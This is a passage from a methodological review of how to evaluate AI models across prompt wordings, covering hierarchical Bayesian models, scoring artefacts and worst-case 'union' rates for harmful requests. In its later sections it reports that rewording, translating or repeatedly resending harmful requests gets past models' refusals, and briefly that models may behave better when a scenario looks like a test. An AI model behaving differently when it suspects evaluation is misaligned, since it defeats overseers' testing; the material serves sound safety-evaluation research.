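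Separating the interaction from noise requires repeated runs. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) crossed 1,000 complaints with 36 personas, rewrites from two models and six orders of the answer options, and recorded one score per combination from the AI system Jev. Differences between the two rewriting models accounted for 47% of the variance within complaints. But with only one score per combination, the analysis could not distinguish the four-way interaction from residual noise. The problem is worse for yes-or-no outcomes, where a single run of each combination provides almost no information about $\sigma_c$.

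### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model also gives an estimate for each wording. An evaluator could take each observed rate at face value, or could give every wording the same pooled rate. Partial pooling lies between the two. If the analyst holds $\mu$ and $\tau$ at their estimates, the log-odds for wording $i$ become

$$\hat\theta_i = B_i\, y_i + (1-B_i)\,\hat\mu, \qquad B_i = \frac{\hat\tau^2}{\hat\tau^2 + v_i}.$$

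When a wording's sampling variance $v_i$ is small, the weight $B_i$ on its own data is close to 1. The estimates for the six paraphrases move as follows.

| Wording | Observed rate | Weight on own data | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 59% | 4.1% |
| B | 5% | 78% | 6.0% |
| C | 8% | 85% | 8.4% |
| D | 12% | 89% | 11.9% |
| E | 20% | 92% | 19.1% |
| F | 31% | 94% | 29.4% |

The estimate for wording A moves most because two bad outcomes in 100 runs are weak evidence of its true rate. That rate could easily be 4% or 5%, and rates as low as 2% look unusual given the results for the other five wordings. The pull towards the middle, called shrinkage, also corrects for a selection effect, because the lowest observed rate is probably low partly by chance.

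Shrinkage can hide a dangerous wording when runs are few. Under the same $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\tau$, a wording that produced 3 bad outcomes in 5 runs (60%) would get a pooled estimate of 28%. That may be the best guess, but an evaluator looking for dangerous wordings should run this one again before accepting the estimate.

### Priors on τ

The calculation above treats $\hat\tau$ as exact, though six wordings leave it very uncertain. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior for τ, a distribution over its plausible values before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior. Its conclusions then average over the remaining uncertainty about τ. This also keeps the estimate of τ from being exactly zero, which can happen with the classical estimate.

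With few wordings, however, the choice of prior can matter more than the data. The table below gives the posterior median of τ for three of the paraphrases and for all six, using the normal approximation for the log-odds and a flat prior on the mean. The half-normal distribution is the positive half of a bell curve, and the half-t is the positive half of a similar curve with heavier tails.

| Prior on τ | Wordings B, D and F (5%, 12%, 31%) | All six wordings |
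|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Half-t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

With the same data from three wordings, a wording one standard deviation worse than the median has 1.2 times the median wording's odds of a bad outcome under the first prior and about four times under the third. The first prior puts 95% of its probability on τ below 0.2, so even three rates ranging from 5% to 31% barely change the estimate of τ. With six wordings, the estimates under the two wider priors move closer together, but the data still don't outweigh the narrow prior.

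Adding items does not solve this in a crossed design, because five templates are five draws from the population of templates whether the evaluator applies them to 10 items or 1,000. Nesting paraphrases within items provides more information about the variation between wordings. If each of 100 items has three wordings of its own, the analysis has 200 degrees of freedom for that variation, compared with two if all the items share the same three templates. This assumes that the variation is about the same size for every item.

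*Knowledge without Wisdom* shows the problem in real data. It tested 16 language models with each of its three kinds of prompt, asking them to rate teaching from classroom transcripts against a rubric. It used a Bayesian model to divide up the squared error of these ratings, judged against a measure of how much the teachers' students learned. The main effect of the prompt accounted for a median of 2% of the variance, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 58%. The choice of language model accounted for a median of 7%, with a narrower interval of 2–18%.

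*Knowledge without Wisdom* interprets the long upper tail for prompts as brittleness, meaning that a prompt can occasionally introduce large errors, but the small number of prompts is a simpler explanation. The four rubric items had an equally wide interval (1–62%), and all the standard deviations had the same half-t prior as in the last row of the table. A second fit without priors gave similar point estimates, which supports the 2% but not the interval. The three-way interaction between language model, prompt and transcript was easier to estimate because it had many more combinations. Its share was 14% (4–17%), so the prompt clearly mattered for particular transcripts, whatever its average effect.

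### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has built software for hierarchical Bayesian models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators need it because runs of AI agents can cost hundreds of dollars per task, which leaves too little data for conventional methods. The paper demonstrates the software on capability benchmarks, not on safety tests or reworded prompts, but the layers of the models could equally represent items and wordings.

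Their first example combines 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of the coding questions right and 84% of the reasoning questions. Combining all the answers gives about 78%, which is close to the reasoning score because there are more than five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains. A plain average of the domain rates would also keep the larger domain from dominating. The same problem arises when evaluators run some wordings far more often than others.

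This example doesn't show Luettgau and colleagues' further claim that conventional error bars are too narrow. They compare one standard error with a 95% Bayesian interval, which would be about twice as wide even if the two methods agreed. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding score runs from 44% to 50%, and theirs runs from 44% to 49%. With over a thousand questions in each domain, partial pooling has almost no effect.

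In the third example, which is closer to the intended conditions, four language models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with about 10 repeats per task. On most tasks a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate drawn from a flexible distribution, predicted these results better than a binomial one. Refusals may split in the same way across wordings, so evaluators of prompt variants should also compare binomial and beta-binomial models.

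Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two systems perform equivalently if one's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is risky for safety work because a system with very few tests has a very wide interval, which can contain almost any other system's interval. A barely tested model could therefore count as equivalent to one that thousands of runs had shown to be safe. Evaluators can avoid this by setting the largest acceptable difference in advance and checking whether the interval for the difference stays within that limit.

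*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares four methods implemented in the HiBayES package: naive confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples individual items, a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related items, and hierarchical Bayesian models. The first two ignore the hierarchy and gave biased estimates, which could make two AI models appear to differ when they do not. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the hierarchy, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agentic benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

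Stability is useful when each run is expensive, but less useful as evidence of accuracy, because a prior that pulls estimates towards a fixed value makes them more stable even if that value is wrong.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that a score may be meant to estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark might have included.

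An AI model's compliance rate on a benchmark and its estimated rate on similar requests in general can have the same value but very different uncertainty. Suppose a model always complies with 10 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the other 90. Its compliance rate on this benchmark is exactly 10%, with no uncertainty. As an estimate for similar requests in general, 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

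Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, the family that includes the equation above. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, the mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averaging, with narrower intervals. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a leaderboard ranking could be statistically sound without establishing which model would do better on new questions.

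The mixed models also show how much inconsistency comes from differences between questions and how much from repeats of the same question. Language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. On the tables, results varied more from question to question but were more consistent when a model answered the same question repeatedly. The logic problems showed the opposite pattern. In a safety test, the first pattern would mean that certain requests reliably get past the model's safeguards, and the second that many requests do if the user keeps trying.

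NIST's distinction concerns questions, but it also applies to wordings. An evaluation can target three different estimands: the rate for these items in these wordings, for these items in any ordinary wording, or for new items in new wordings. The second adds variance from the choice of wording, and the third also adds variance from the choice of items.

### Sequential evaluation

Bayesian methods can also guide an evaluation while it is running. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives every prompt its own beta prior, a distribution over rates from 0 to 1. After $r$ target responses in $n$ runs, a $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$ prior becomes a $\text{Beta}(\alpha + r,\ \beta + n - r)$ posterior, so updating only requires adding counts. The evaluator can draw from these posteriors to estimate any summary, such as the mean rate, the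 number of prompts with rates above a threshold or the rate for the worst prompt.

The summaries can give very different impressions. On GAIA, an agent answered 17 of 27 questions (63%) correctly in a single run. Repeated runs put its average at 54%, and the most probable number of questions with a success rate above 90% was six. GPT-4o mini refused most of the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench almost every time, but there was a 90% probability that it would refuse at least one of the 100 in fewer than 2% of runs.

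The sequential part of the algorithm chooses which prompt to run next. It calculates how much one more run of each prompt should reduce uncertainty about how many prompts are above the threshold, runs the most informative one, updates that prompt's posterior and repeats. The posterior remains valid when earlier results determine the next prompt, whereas the usual confidence intervals assume that the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance. On two agent benchmarks, the simplest version needed 43–44% fewer runs than cycling through all the prompts equally, and on MT-Bench it needed over 50% fewer.

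On JailbreakBench, the algorithm saved no runs at the chosen refusal-rate threshold of 95%. Most prompts had refusal rates near or above that threshold, and confirming such a high rate takes many runs per prompt. With a uniform prior, an evaluator needs 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate exceeds 95%, but only 13 to be equally sure that it exceeds 80%. The algorithm did save 54–84% of the runs at thresholds of 80% or lower, but safety evaluators often want assurance at stricter thresholds, where it helps least.

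Kher and colleagues treat prompts as independent and leave hierarchical modelling to future work, so their method gives no estimate for an untested prompt. Assuming independence also distorts the estimate for the worst prompt. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts 50 times each and never sees a bad outcome. With separate uniform priors, the posterior median for the highest bad-outcome rate among them is about 9%, because each prompt's posterior has a small upper tail and the maximum is the largest of 100 draws. A hierarchical model would use the clean results from the other 99 prompts as evidence about each one, and its estimate would be much lower.

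### Checking the assumptions

These gains depend on assumptions. NIST acknowledges that mixed models require more assumptions than simple averages, but says they also provide some ways to check them. The equation above assumes that wording effects follow a bell curve and that wordings are exchangeable draws. Near-duplicates violate the second assumption, which is why *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) clusters similar prompts.

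A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model could have produced the data. The analyst uses the model to simulate many datasets and compares them with the real one on a feature that matters, such as the number of wordings with no bad outcomes or the highest rate for any wording. If the real data have 30 wordings that always fail and the simulations rarely have more than five, the bell curve is wrong. Ranking models by predictive accuracy, as Luettgau and colleagues do on GAIA, cannot replace this check, because the best of three models may still fit badly.

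Held-out data can show whether pooling helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet, on five tasks. It fitted statistical models that treated the tasks separately and others that partially pooled them, and used leave-one-out cross-validation to select the hierarchical model of individual participants. For claims about new wordings, an evaluator should hold out all runs of one wording at a time, since holding out single runs only tests predictions for wordings already in the data.

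Priors need the same scrutiny. Luettgau and colleagues answer the charge that priors are subjective by pointing out that a stated prior can be criticised. They recommend simulating from the prior before fitting, to see whether it implies sensible results. Their own default prior for overall performance suits a benchmark that models often fail, but it would not pass this check in the many safety evaluations that test for rare misbehaviour. It is a normal prior on the log-odds with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of its probability on rates between 12% and 88%, and only about two in a million on rates below 1%. If an evaluator used it and saw no bad outcomes in 600 independent runs, the most probable rate would still be about 0.8%, above the upper 95% limit of 0.5% from a standard calculation.

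Because no prior for τ is obviously right and few wordings are available, the evaluator can repeat the analysis under several priors and publish all the results. If the release decision changes when the scale of a half-normal prior on τ is raised from 0.5 to 1, the evaluation needs more wordings.

Approximate computation can also make intervals too narrow. Hierarchical models rarely have exact formulas for the posterior, so analysts usually draw thousands of samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Faster methods approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, used a fast method for its item-level model of refusals. It reports a narrower interval than a conventional analysis and attributes this partly to the approximation, which understates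 the tails when there are few items. Full sampling is practical for most prompt evaluations because fitting the hierarchical model requires no further calls to the AI system. Running several chains and checking that they agree will reveal most sampler failures, but not a badly chosen model.

The opacity of hierarchical models is harder to remove. Anyone can recompute a percentage from counts, but readers cannot easily see why a hierarchical model moved an estimate, particularly in sparse designs. *DEPART* (2026), which compares language models across benchmarks and languages, describes the shrinkage of estimates for combinations with few observations as an advantage of the method. A regulator might see the same shrinkage as a way to make a bad result look milder. Publishing the raw counts for every item and wording beside the pooled estimates lets readers see each adjustment and other analysts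 refit the data.

Simulation can test the whole procedure before the evaluator pays for any runs. The evaluator invents a population of wordings with a known τ, generates data from the planned numbers of items, wordings and repeats, and fits the model, then does all of this a few hundred times. If the 95% intervals contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time, the design or the prior needs to change. Keller and colleagues used simulated benchmarks alongside real ones because nobody knows the true generalized accuracy of a real language model.

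## The view that wording matters little when scoring is sound

Some researchers think that all sensible wordings of a prompt give nearly the same result, and that most of the dramatic evidence to the contrary comes from scoring methods that mark right answers wrong. If they are right, random-effects and hierarchical models add little to justify the extra wordings, extra runs and more complicated analysis they require. Evaluators should then put their resources into better scoring and more items, and can usually keep a single prompt.

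### The evidence for large wording effects

The worry about prompt wording began with formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details such as capital letters, spaces and separators while leaving the task unchanged. With several open models, accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. How well a format worked for one model was also a poor predictor of how well it worked for another.

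Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested phrasing rather than formatting. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, and kept about 200 per task. The choice of paraphrase made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average but raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's score by 46 points.

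Lack of ability doesn't easily explain some of these results. Mizrahi and colleagues asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 which of two words rhymes with a third. Its accuracy was 8% with a comma before the two options and 85% with a colon, although guessing would get about 50%. With a comma, the question becomes something like "Which word is a rhyme for 'cat', 'hat' or 'dog'?" A model could read this as a request for a new word, and would presumably be marked wrong for giving one. Scoring on the BIG-bench tasks was also strict, with only an exact match to the expected text counted as correct.

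Accuracy varied less on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran 15 open models on it with 100 prompt templates each. Averaged over all subjects, each model's accuracy varied relatively little, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst of the 100 templates was typically around 10 points. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, a gap that size between the two extremes corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 2 points.

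Testing every template on every question is expensive, so Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval, which runs a small sample of template-question pairs and predicts the rest. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers question $j$ correctly under template $i$ is

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. On MMLU this approach recovered the distribution of accuracy over 100 templates for about the price of two ordinary evaluations. Unlike the hierarchical model for items and templates, it has no interaction term, so its predictions assume that a template that helps on one question helps on all of them. But it does give evaluators a cheap way to check whether their single prompt is typical.

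### Scoring the same benchmarks in two ways

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether the differences between prompts come from the models' answers or from the scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates that changed the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format, but not the question itself. They scored the responses with the customary method, where one existed, and also with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and used it to check whether the response matched the correct answer.

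The usual way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and take the highest as its answer, without reading the response. This can go wrong if a template leads the model to begin with a phrase such as "I have chosen option B", because the probabilities at the point where the software measures them may then be a poor guide to the model's choice.

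On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the customary method put the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, anywhere from 25% to 90%. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points. With four options, 25% is what random guessing would achieve. Under the model judge, average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper gives the judged range as 0.17, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation across 12 templates; 0.017 would fit.)

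The judge also reduced variation in an older model, so the stability was not only a result of testing newer ones. When Hua and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge cut the standard deviation of its scores across prompt variants from 14 points to 2. Scoring can also be sound without a language model. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the standard scoring software recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and its results were as stable as the judge's.

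The table shows how well the templates agreed on the ranking of models. A correlation of 1 means every template produced the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated on average. The last column comes from human annotators, who marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, customary scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
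|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | – | 0.81 | 88% |

Better scoring helped on every benchmark where there was room for improvement, but it did not always make the rankings stable. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation between different templates' rankings of the four open models reached only 0.50. It was 0.90 with three stronger commercial models included, but rankings will be more similar across templates when some models are clearly better than others.

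The human annotations also show that an average can be stable even when individual answers are not. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions got the same mark under every template, which Hua and colleagues cite as evidence that templates have minimal impact. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. This is a demanding test, because a question fails it if just one of the 12 templates gives a different result. If each template had an independent chance of under 3% of changing the mark, that would be enough to produce the 27%. The changes largely cancelled out in the average, as interactions between items and templates usually do.

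### Four good variants and one bad one

Messing's analysis of MMLU avoids the problem of judges because it scores answers against a key. He tested three models on 200 questions with four prompt variants. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% under the worst variant to 85.3% under the best. Differences between questions within a subject category accounted for 72.2% of the variance of the average score, while all the terms involving the prompt together accounted for 2.7%.

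These figures strongly support using a single prompt. With 200 questions and an accuracy of about 85%, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 2.5 points. A range of 1.4 points over four variants suggests a standard deviation between variants of about 0.7 points. The combined standard error is 2.6 points, so an evaluator who used one variant and ignored wording would understate the standard error by only about 4%. Doubling the number of questions would reduce the error far more than adding variants.

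That advice holds only while there are more questions to add. Messing ran a simulation of evaluators with different budgets. For those who kept to one prompt variant, error stopped falling once they had used all the available questions. Those who then spread their remaining runs over several variants eventually cut their error to about half that level. Many safety benchmarks are small and fixed, and an evaluator who has used every item is in this position.

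Messing also wrote a fifth variant, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Models then wrote longer responses, and many were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. He excluded the variant because it broke his rule that every variant must ask for the same answer format.

Excluding the variant was reasonable because it mostly measured how often responses hit the length limit. But an evaluator who had used only that wording would have published a badly misleading score, and could not have told from the score alone that the wording was at fault. Evaluators should also set the rules for which variants to include before seeing any results. Otherwise they can make any model look stable by discarding the variants that disagree.

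### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) provide the most extensive recent evidence on the other side in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions themselves, testing eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks with four kinds of change. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost under the most damaging change of each kind.

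| Model | Typos, spacing, dropped words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added persona, emotional or explanatory text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The last column supports the view that wording matters little. Seven of the eight models lost 1.2 points or less under the worst of three kinds of paraphrase. The exception was GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and those by real users could be messier. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

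The other columns are harder to dismiss, although the typo test was severe. By default, each word had a 50% chance of being selected for misspelling, and few users make that many typos. Scoring may also have contributed, since the software accepted only an option placed inside a special answer tag. A model that chose the right option but failed to use the tag correctly would have scored below its ability, which is the kind of error that Hua and colleagues describe.

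Sound scoring does not remove every effect of wording. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, splitting words in the prompt led models to copy the split words into their code. One program contained "numbe r" where it needed "number", so it could not run. A lenient judge might have passed it because the logic was right. The failure is a scoring artefact if the evaluator wants to measure reasoning, but a real effect if the evaluator wants to measure usable code.

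Romanou and colleagues also found that a single prompt change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A ranking counts as altered if any two models swap places, so small changes in accuracy can alter it when models are close. They attribute about half of the variance in most open models' results, and more than a quarter in the commercial models' results, to the prompt changes. They ran each prompt once, so these shares include run-to-run noise and are upper limits.

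### Why the shares disagree

A prompt share of 2.7% and one of about 50% seem to contradict each other, but they are shares of different quantities. Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of individual right and wrong answers. If $p_i$ is the proportion of wordings under which the model gets question $i$ right, the total variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \operatorname{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big].$$

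The first term measures differences in difficulty between questions. The second measures how much the result for a typical question changes with the wording, and is zero if the model gets each question either right under every wording or wrong under every wording.

A benchmark score can be very stable even when wording accounts for a large share of the variance in single answers. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right under every wording, 10% wrong under every wording, and the other 30% right under half of the wordings. Its average accuracy is 75%. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.075 comes from wording, so the prompt share is 40%. But if the changes on different questions are unrelated, the standard deviation of accuracy from one wording to another is only 1.9 points on a 200-question benchmark and 0.6 points on a 2,000-question one.

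Messing, by contrast, breaks down the variance of an average over 200 questions and four variants. Averaging over four variants divides every prompt variance term by four. By his formula, the prompt share would be about 10% if the same test used one variant. The remaining difference from Brittlebench could come from the harsher changes, the weaker models, the run-to-run noise and the scoring.

The size of the prompt's effect also depends on which outcome is measured, even within a single experiment. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% in how many ideas the models produced.

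The 36% also depends heavily on which prompts Haase and colleagues included. Five of the 10 used deliberate strategies, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet or warning it to avoid generic ideas. An evaluator would not normally count these as variants of one item. Of the other five, one was the baseline and four made minor changes to it, such as new phrasing, a different order or spelling mistakes. For these five alone, the published means and standard deviations imply a prompt share of about 10%.

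The choice of models can change the prompt share just as much. Gemini 3 Pro scored far above the other 11 models on originality, which increases the variance between models and shrinks every other share. Leaving it out of the last calculation would double the prompt share to about 20%, although the wordings affect the remaining models no more than before. A share of variance therefore has the same weakness as I², and evaluators deciding whether one prompt is enough should look at the standard deviation across wordings.

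### From accuracy to refusal and deception

The evidence favours the view that wording has little effect on average accuracy on a large benchmark when the instructions are ordinary and the scoring is sound. But most of that evidence concerns questions with a known correct answer, and safety evaluations usually measure something else.

The argument about scoring does apply to safety evaluations. An evaluator who detects refusals by searching for "I'm sorry" will count "That isn't something I can help with" as compliance. If one wording of a request tends to produce the first phrase and another the second, the model will seem to comply more often with the second wording, even if it refuses both equally often. A judge that reads the whole response should avoid this error, but judges of harmfulness have no answer key to compare the response with and may make other errors.

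The argument that models are robust to wording applies less well to safety evaluations. The boiling point of water is the same however a user asks for it, so developers can train a model to give one answer to every phrasing. But whether to help with a risky request depends partly on who is asking and why, and the wording is often the only evidence the model has. A curt demand and an anxious explanation may ask for the same instructions but suggest different people. The task therefore requires some sensitivity to wording. In a test of deception, the wording can also make a scenario look more or less like a test, and a model may behave better when the scenario looks like one.

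The templates that Hua and colleagues used also differ from rewordings of a request because they change only the instructions around a question. Many safety items have no such instructions, since the user's request is the entire prompt. Results on paraphrased questions, such as those in Brittlebench, are a closer comparison, but they still measure whether a model answers correctly, not whether it is willing to answer.

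Differences that are harmless for accuracy can be serious for rare misbehaviour. A rise in accuracy from 83.9% to 85.3% would hardly affect anyone's opinion of a model, but the same 1.4-point rise in a failure rate, from 0.1% to 1.5%, would mean 15 times as many failures. Average accuracy stays stable because differences between wordings cancel out. This is less reassuring for misbehaviour, especially if users can keep rephrasing until something works, because a refusal under one wording does not undo the harm from compliance under another.

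Evaluators can test the single-prompt assumption directly on the behaviour they care about. Hua and colleagues had three students each mark 3,600 answers, which took about six hours per student. Borderline refusals would take longer to judge than exam answers, but 50 requests in 12 wordings produce only 600 responses, so people could read them all.

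## The view that the worst wording is what counts

Some safety researchers think evaluations should not average over wordings, because refusals do not undo the harm from a single harmful response. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, makes the general argument that mainstream AI research rewards good average performance, but safety research has to limit the worst outcomes. A system with an excellent average can still have rare and severe failures. Navaie compares this with commercial aviation, where the design target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI lacks the data to set such a number, so Navaie takes only the principle that evidence should be stronger when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse. The aviation target is a rate, though, so the comparison supports requiring very low failure rates more than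 it supports ignoring rates.

Some benchmarks already count a task as failed if any attempt at it fails. In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 110 ordinary office tasks that are easy to complete in a harmful way, such as scheduling a meeting without revealing an employee's resignation on a shared calendar. Each agent attempted each task five times, and a task counted as safe only if all five attempts were safe. GPT-6 Astra was safe on 72.7% of tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. When one safe attempt in five was enough, DeepSeek moved ahead of Gemini, with 51.8% against 46.4%. The five attempts at each task used the same wording, but an evaluator can apply the same rule to different wordings.

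### Five forms of 370 harmful requests

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, did this with 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. Each request had a standard English wording and four other forms: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mix of English and Chinese, and an indirect framing. Five models received identical texts at temperature 0. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each response contained usable harmful content, and its labels agreed closely with a human annotator's on a sample of 185 responses.

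The mean rate of harmful responses across the five models varied little, staying between 8% and 13% for every form. Zhou and colleagues compared each of the four new forms with the standard wording on each model. Only six of the 20 differences were significant after correction for multiple testing, and most of those six were reductions in harm. Few requests changed outcome in any one comparison, so the tests could have missed moderate effects.

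The union rate is the share of items on which a model misbehaves under at least one of the tested variants. It was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the rate for the worst single form, because different requests failed under different forms. The table gives percentages of the 370 requests, and the means are calculated from the published rates for each form.

| Model | Standard wording | Mean of five forms | Worst single form | Union rate | Safe in standard wording, unsafe in another |
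|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the standard wording gives an optimistic estimate, which is true for the union rate. But for three of the five models, the standard wording produced more harmful responses than the average form did, so it gave a pessimistic estimate of the mean rate. The choice between the two rates also affects which model looks safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower mean rate than DeepSeek-V3 but a higher union rate.

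Chance could inflate a union rate, because a model has more opportunities to fail in five tries than in one. To check this, Zhou and colleagues sent the standard wording to two of the models five times. DeepSeek-V3's text differed in 98% of repeats, but none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe for either model (95% confidence interval 0–1.0%). Run-to-run noise at temperature 0 therefore cannot explain the 9.2% and 6.2% of requests on which these two models failed only in a new form. The check did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had by far the largest gap, and it cannot detect whether a judge misreads one form more often than another.

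The confidence intervals for the gap between the union rate and the rate for the worst single form exclude zero for all five models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a gap was almost certain in advance. The union rate can't be lower than the rate for any single form, and it is higher than the worst form's rate if even one request fails under another form but not under the worst one. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its existence.

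A new form can also change what the request asks for. The judge rated the harmful intent as preserved in 92–94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but in only 82% of the indirect framings. Excluding the versions that did not preserve the intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's union rate only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

Zhou and colleagues ran the same procedure on 250 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that look risky. Each model answered 6–18% of these prompts in the standard wording but refused them in another form. Rewording therefore seems to make refusals less predictable for both harmless and harmful prompts, although the two sets covered different topics, so their rates are not strictly comparable. Evaluators who report a union rate need a control like this, because a model that refuses everything has a union rate of zero. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM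 Refusals?* (2025) points out that existing benchmarks of excessive refusal mainly test each prompt separately, so they cannot detect these reversals.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. One annotator did all the human checking, the study covered only English and Chinese, and a cap on response length may have cut off some harmful content. Three of the four new forms came from the same machine-translation system, so their failures may overlap more than those of independently written variants. The five forms were also not sampled from any defined population, so the union rates describe only these forms.

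### How a union rate grows

Adding a wording can raise a union rate but cannot lower it. In Zhou and colleagues' data, one form chosen at random detected on average 53% of the requests that failed under any of the five forms, and three forms detected 85%. All five detected 100% by definition.

More attempts can greatly raise the share of requests that produce at least one harmful response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each without rewording them. When each model gave its most predictable response, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each failed on 1.6% of requests and Phi-4 on 1.0%. Over 10,000 runs, the share of requests with at least one harmful response was 74% for Llama, 64% for Qwen and 27% for Phi-4. Union rates from five attempts and from fifty are therefore not comparable, even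 for the same model.

Evaluators can solve part of this problem by calculating the union rate for a common number of wordings. If a request fails under $c$ of $m$ tested wordings, the chance that $k$ of them, picked at random, include at least one failure is

$$1 - \binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

For a request that fails under 2 of 10 wordings, this gives 0.78 when $k$ is 5. Averaging over requests gives the expected union rate for five wordings. The evaluator can compare this with the union rate from a benchmark that used only five, as long as both drew on a similar range of wordings.

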